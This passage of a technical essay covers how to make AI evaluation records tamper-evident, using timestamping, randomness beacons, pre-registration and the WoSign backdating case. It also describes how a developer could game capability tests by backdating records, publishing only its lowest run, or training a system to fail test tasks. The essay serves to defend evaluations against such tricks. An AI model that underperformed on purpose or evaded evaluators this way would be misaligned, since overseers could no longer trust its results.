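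Investigators may not need to see the whole record. If it is a small Merkle tree, with a separate random string for each part, its holder can disclose the score and the system's name and prove that both belong to the logged record, while keeping the tasks secret. Whoever creates the record has to structure it this way from the start. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that removing a file path or private text from a hash-chained entry later breaks the chain. For the same reason, their system can delete the record of an entire run but not a single entry within it.

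## Proving when a record was made and that no runs are missing

A developer may want to lie about a test's date as well as its result. Suppose it released its system on 10 March without testing it. In June it could write a test record dated 3 March, so that the test seems to have come before the release. Or it might have tested an early, weaker version in January and later present that result as a new one from March.

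*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) describes the two proofs needed to establish when a record was made. To show that the record existed before a given moment, its author has to cause an event that depends on the record and that other people can observe, such as an outsider signing the record's hash. To show that the record was created after a given moment, the author has to include something in it that nobody could have predicted before then.

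### Fixing a run to one hour

At 14:00 on 3 March, an evaluator downloads the latest number from drand, a public randomness beacon. Several organisations run drand together so that no single one can work out a number early. The evaluator copies the number into the evaluation record, runs the 500 tasks and enters the score. At 15:00, a timestamping service signs the record's hash together with the time. Somebody must have finished the record within that hour, because nobody could have known the number before 14:00 and the service could not have signed the hash before the record existed.

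But the run may be older than the record, since the evaluator could have run the test in January and added the beacon's number to the old result on 3 March. The software can tie the number to the run by using it as the seed for the model's random choice of tokens. Anyone with the weights and repeatable software, such as Verde's, can then rerun a few tasks with the same seed. If the answers match, nobody could have computed them before 14:00. Outsiders can't make this check on a closed model because they don't have its weights.

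A run that took place entirely within the hour may still have used a weakened copy of the system, or a grading script that changed a score of 155 to 60. The evaluator may also have run the test several times that afternoon and had only the lowest score timestamped.

### Who has to help backdate a record

The table shows whose help the developer would need in June to get a timestamp for 3 March.

| Timestamping method | Who has to collude with the developer |
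|---|---|
| One authority (RFC 3161) | The authority, or a thief with its key |
| Linked timestamps | The service, and every client whose certificate a challenger asks to see |
| Linked timestamps with hashes printed in a newspaper | Collusion is not enough for dates before the last printed hash |
| Signatures from *k* clients that the record's hash selects | All *k* clients |
| Bitcoin, through OpenTimestamps | Miners with more than half of the network's computing power, for months |
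| Roughtime with a 5-of-7 rule | Five time servers |

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), better known as RFC 3161, defines the single-authority method. The authority receives a hash, adds the time and a serial number, and signs the result. It must not examine the hash beyond checking its type and length, so it learns nothing about the record. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better, which is precise enough. But the protocol does not prevent the authority from signing a false time. An evaluator could reduce this risk by getting timestamps from seven authorities and having readers require five matching times.

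#### Linking each timestamp to the next

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) aims for a service that cannot issue a false timestamp, even deliberately. In its linking scheme, the service numbers its certificates, and each certificate includes the hash submitted by the previous client and a hash of the earlier links. The service also tells each client who the next client is.

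Suppose the service issued certificates 500 and 501 on 3 March, and in June the developer wants a record placed between them. Client 501 already holds a certificate that links to number 500 and not to the developer's record. A suspicious reader can ask client 501 for that certificate, then ask client 502 for the next, and so on. To fool the reader, the service would have to prepare a false chain longer than the reader is willing to check. Haber and Stornetta consider this the only possible fraud, but the service may need few accomplices if it can invent the clients.

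Printing a hash from the chain in a newspaper closes most of this gap. If the service printed one every week, a false chain starting on 3 March would have to match every hash printed since then, which readers could look up in a library. The service could still backdate a record by a few days, to just after the last printed hash. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), a company called Surety has used these ideas since 1995, publishing its hashes in the New York Times.

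Haber and Stornetta also propose a scheme with no central service. The record's hash determines which *k* clients must sign the date, so the developer can't pick clients who will collude with it. If 30% of the clients are dishonest and *k* is seven, a given hash selects only dishonest clients with probability 0.3^7, or about one in 4,600. Haber and Stornetta expected forgers to have trouble finding a plausible document with such a hash. But if an evaluation record contains a random string, the developer can change the string and try again thousands of times a second. If *k* is 50, the developer would need about 10^26 attempts.

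#### Bitcoin and Roughtime

OpenTimestamps is a free service that combines many users' hashes in a Merkle tree and puts the root in Bitcoin's public ledger. Miners add a block to the ledger about every ten minutes, and each block takes a lot of computing. The blocks form a hash chain, so attackers who wanted to insert a record 90 days back would have to redo every block since then while the real chain kept growing. With twice the computing power of all the other miners combined, they would catch up after another 90 days, and everyone with a copy of the ledger would notice. The servers that collect the hashes can lose or refuse a record but cannot backdate it. Miners set the time on their own blocks, and Bitcoin's rules allow errors of an hour or more, so a Bitcoin timestamp alone could not confirm the one-hour window in the example.

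*Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026), an IETF draft, describes an experimental protocol for setting computer clocks. A computer sends a random number to a time server, which signs a reply that depends on the number and gives the current time. To date a record, an evaluator could replace the random number with a hash of the record and a random string. In Google's *Roughtime Ecosystem*, the computer builds its request to the next server from a hash of the last reply, which proves the order of the replies. If one server gives a date in June and the next gives 3 March of the same year, the signed replies prove that at least one server gave a false time.

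A forger would not collect such evidence against its accomplice. It could ask the corrupt server first, and a reply of "3 March" followed by several of "June" would show no contradiction, because the dates are in order. Readers therefore have to name the servers and require, say, five of seven to give nearly the same time. Ladd and Dansarie also leave open who would judge a server accused of lying, and mention an online forum as a simple option.

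#### Timestamps that outlast a key

A timestamp also limits the damage when somebody steals a relay's signing key. The thief can sign new records, but cannot get an honest service to stamp them with a date before the theft. Readers can therefore keep trusting any record whose signature was timestamped before the theft.

A timestamp may become unreliable years later, for instance if somebody finds a way to produce two records with the same hash. Bayer and colleagues recommend getting a new timestamp from a stronger method before that happens. The new timestamp has to cover both the record and the old certificate. Haber and Stornetta had proposed stamping only the certificate, which would let a forger substitute another record with the same hash under the old method.

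### WoSign's busy Sunday

A trusted issuer that chooses its own dates can backdate records, as the case of WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, shows. From 1 January 2016, industry rules banned new web certificates that used SHA-1, an ageing hash function. Browsers enforced the ban by rejecting SHA-1 certificates dated 2016 or later. But the authority writes the date in each certificate it issues, so WoSign could keep selling SHA-1 certificates by dating them December 2015.

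The discovery began with StartCom, an Israeli certificate authority that WoSign had bought without disclosing the purchase. On 1 July 2016, Christiaan Ottow reported that a setting in StartCom's automatic service let users choose which authority signed their certificates (Wilson, *WoSign issued SHA-1 SSL certs and backdated the issuance date*). According to Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, a researcher selected WoSign and received two SHA-1 certificates dated 20 December 2015, more than six months earlier.

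Investigators then searched public archives for others. Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* reports 62 certificates with that date, including the researcher's two. WoSign's staff normally issued certificates of this type by hand on working days, and issued noticeably fewer at lunchtime. But 20 December was a Sunday, and the times on the 62 certificates were spread over all 24 hours.

The best evidence came from Certificate Transparency. Six of the certificates contained timestamps, signed by public logs, that were 10 to 28 days later than the certificates' own dates. WoSign must have received these timestamps before it signed the certificates, so, like the beacon's number, they proved that the certificates were signed later than their dates indicated. Among WoSign's 898 certificates of this kind, no others had a gap of more than 51 hours.

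WoSign admitted that the six were improper but blamed delays and a software bug. The bug could explain some of them, since three had log timestamps from 31 December, when SHA-1 was still allowed. WoSign also conceded the researcher's two, but maintained that it had properly issued the other 54 in 2015. Those had no embedded timestamps, so the evidence against them was circumstantial. For example, the SHA-1 certificate of Tyro, an Australian payments company, expired on 7 June 2016. The next day, a replacement from StartCom appeared in the logs, dated 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade.

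According to Google (2016), the investigation concluded that WoSign had knowingly issued improper certificates to get around browser restrictions. In October, Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced that Firefox would reject certificates from either company dated after 21 October. This rule again relied on dates the two companies wrote themselves. Mozilla knew this and threatened to remove both companies immediately and permanently if anyone found more backdating.

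The six certificates had log timestamps only because Chrome required them before giving a site a special display. A regulator that requires outside timestamps on only some evaluation records would let developers backdate the rest. It should also not tie a deadline to a date the developer writes.

### The lowest of twenty runs

Correct dates do not prevent the developer from hiding unwelcome runs. Suppose the system's true success rate is 22%, the limit is 20%, and scores are normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single run scores at or below the limit about 16% of the time. In 20 runs, at least one does about 97% of the time, since 1 − 0.84^20 ≈ 0.97. The lowest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations, or about 3.7 points, below the mean, so a developer that publishes only the lowest score can expect to report about 18.3%.

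All 20 records are authentic, and the published one describes a real run of the real system with the right date. At $40,000 each, the 20 runs cost $800,000, about a quarter of what five bribes cost in the earlier example. But this trick works only when the true rate is near the limit. With a true rate of 31%, the lowest result from 1,000 runs would still average about 24.5%.

#### Registering the runs in advance

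The remedy is for the developer or the evaluator to register the whole test in a public log before it starts. The registration should include:

- the test, the settings and the scoring rule
- the hash of the model's weights
- the number of runs, and how to combine their scores
- the future beacon number that each run will use as its seed

Every run then gets a number, and a missing run counts as a failure. If the registration lists five runs and the log contains only runs 1, 2, 3 and 5, readers should assume that run 4 was over the limit. K-Veritas also counts runs, but only as they happen and only under its observer.

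If the registered result is the average of five runs, its standard deviation is 2/√5, or 0.89 points. A system with a true rate of 22% would then pass about 1.3% of the time.

A developer that sees a run going badly can cut the power, and the log would look the same as after an accidental outage. Treating gaps as failures guards against this, though it seems harsh on an evaluator whose power really does go out. With repeatable software, the evaluator can restart an interrupted run with the same beacon number and get the same answers, so the restart doesn't offer a second chance at a lucky score. A closed model's answers may change on a restart, so treating gaps as failures is safer there.

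The developer has to specify in the registration which beacon numbers it will use as seeds, before the beacon publishes them. If a beacon issued a number every 30 seconds and the developer could choose one afterwards, it could try 120 seeds from a single hour and keep the one with the lowest score.

#### What happens before registration

No log can show runs made privately before registration. A developer might test its system 20 times in secret and then register one more run. If the scores differ only by chance, this gains the developer little, because the private runs don't affect the registered score. The future beacon number stops the developer from reusing the seed of its best private run, which could reproduce that result exactly.

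Private runs are more useful to the developer when it has something to choose from. It could test 20 versions of the system, register one that scores low, and sell another. It could learn which tasks appear and train the system to fail them. If no version scores low enough, it could register nothing. Keeping the tasks secret until registration prevents earlier private runs on them, but the developer sees the tasks when an evaluator first sends them to its endpoint, so a later test needs new ones.

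The developer can also register a test openly, fail it, and start again. Changing a single weight by a tiny amount changes the model's hash but not its abilities, so a search for the published hash would not find the earlier failure. The regulator should require each registration to list all the developer's previous tests of the same product, and count an abandoned registration as a failure.

### Foresight Arena: committing before anyone knows the answer

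Some tests avoid the problem of private runs by asking questions whose answers do not exist yet. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a benchmark on which AI agents forecast events from the betting site Polymarket. Each round has about seven yes-or-no questions. Agents submit their forecasts by commit-reveal on a blockchain, with one deadline for commitments and a later one for reveals. A program on the blockchain scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

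The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The Alpha score is the market's Brier score minus the agent's, so a positive number means the agent did better than the market. If the market's forecast is 60%, the agent's is 80%, and the event happens, the market's Brier score is 0.16, the agent's is 0.04, and Alpha is 0.12.

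The contracts are running, but the paper's results come from a simulation, even though its introduction attributes them to blockchain records. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov promise live results in a later version.

As described, the commitment has the same flaw as InfiCoEvalChain's. A lazy agent could copy a rival's commitment, because the hash covers the round number, the forecasts and a random string but not the agent's identity.

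#### What the relayer can do

Agents can take part without paying blockchain fees by sending signed messages to a relayer, a server that checks and submits them. The relayer cannot forge or alter a forecast, because the contract verifies the agent's signature. But it can block one by dropping the agent's commitment or holding it until the deadline has passed. It could also keep an agent's forecasts out of the scores by refusing to pass on a reveal. An agent can avoid the relayer by paying the fees and submitting directly.

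In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's system, the blockchain preserves every forecast that an agent reveals, but they describe no penalty for an agent that commits to a forecast and never reveals it. An agent could therefore withhold a forecast if an event goes against it between the commit and reveal deadlines, despite their claim that an agent's track record "cannot be falsified or selectively reported".

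A developer can also enter many agents under different names and advertise only the best one. The paper presents the relayer's limit of one commitment per agent per round as protection against fake identities, but anyone can register more agents. In the simulation, the best agent's average Alpha over 50 rounds was 0.0049, with a standard error of 0.0036. If a developer entered 20 agents that only matched the market on average, and their results varied independently with the same standard error, the best would show an Alpha of about 0.0067. Registration needs an identity check to prevent this.

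#### Where the outside data come from

Foresight Arena takes its outcomes from Polymarket through the Gnosis Conditional Token Framework, a set of blockchain contracts that record how each bet ended. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call this "trustless", but acknowledge that it inherits the security of Polymarket's own process. UMA's token holders settled the Polymarket bet on Ukraine's minerals deal as "yes" although no agreement had been announced. If an agent in Foresight Arena had given the deal a 5% chance, that decision would have changed its Brier score from 0.0025 to 0.9025.

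Alpha depends on market prices that another party supplies. A "curator" transaction writes them to the blockchain after each round's commitment deadline. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov stress that the curator is a program, not a person, but someone has to give it the prices because Polymarket's order book is not on the blockchain. If that party entered 50% instead of 60% in the example above, the market's Brier score would rise to 0.25 and the agent's Alpha would rise from 0.12 to 0.21. Every agent in the round would gain the same amount, so the ranking would not change, but all of them would seem better at beating the market. An agent's owner could get the same effect by trading in a quiet market just before the deadline to move the price, and the record would then be accurate but the price misleading.
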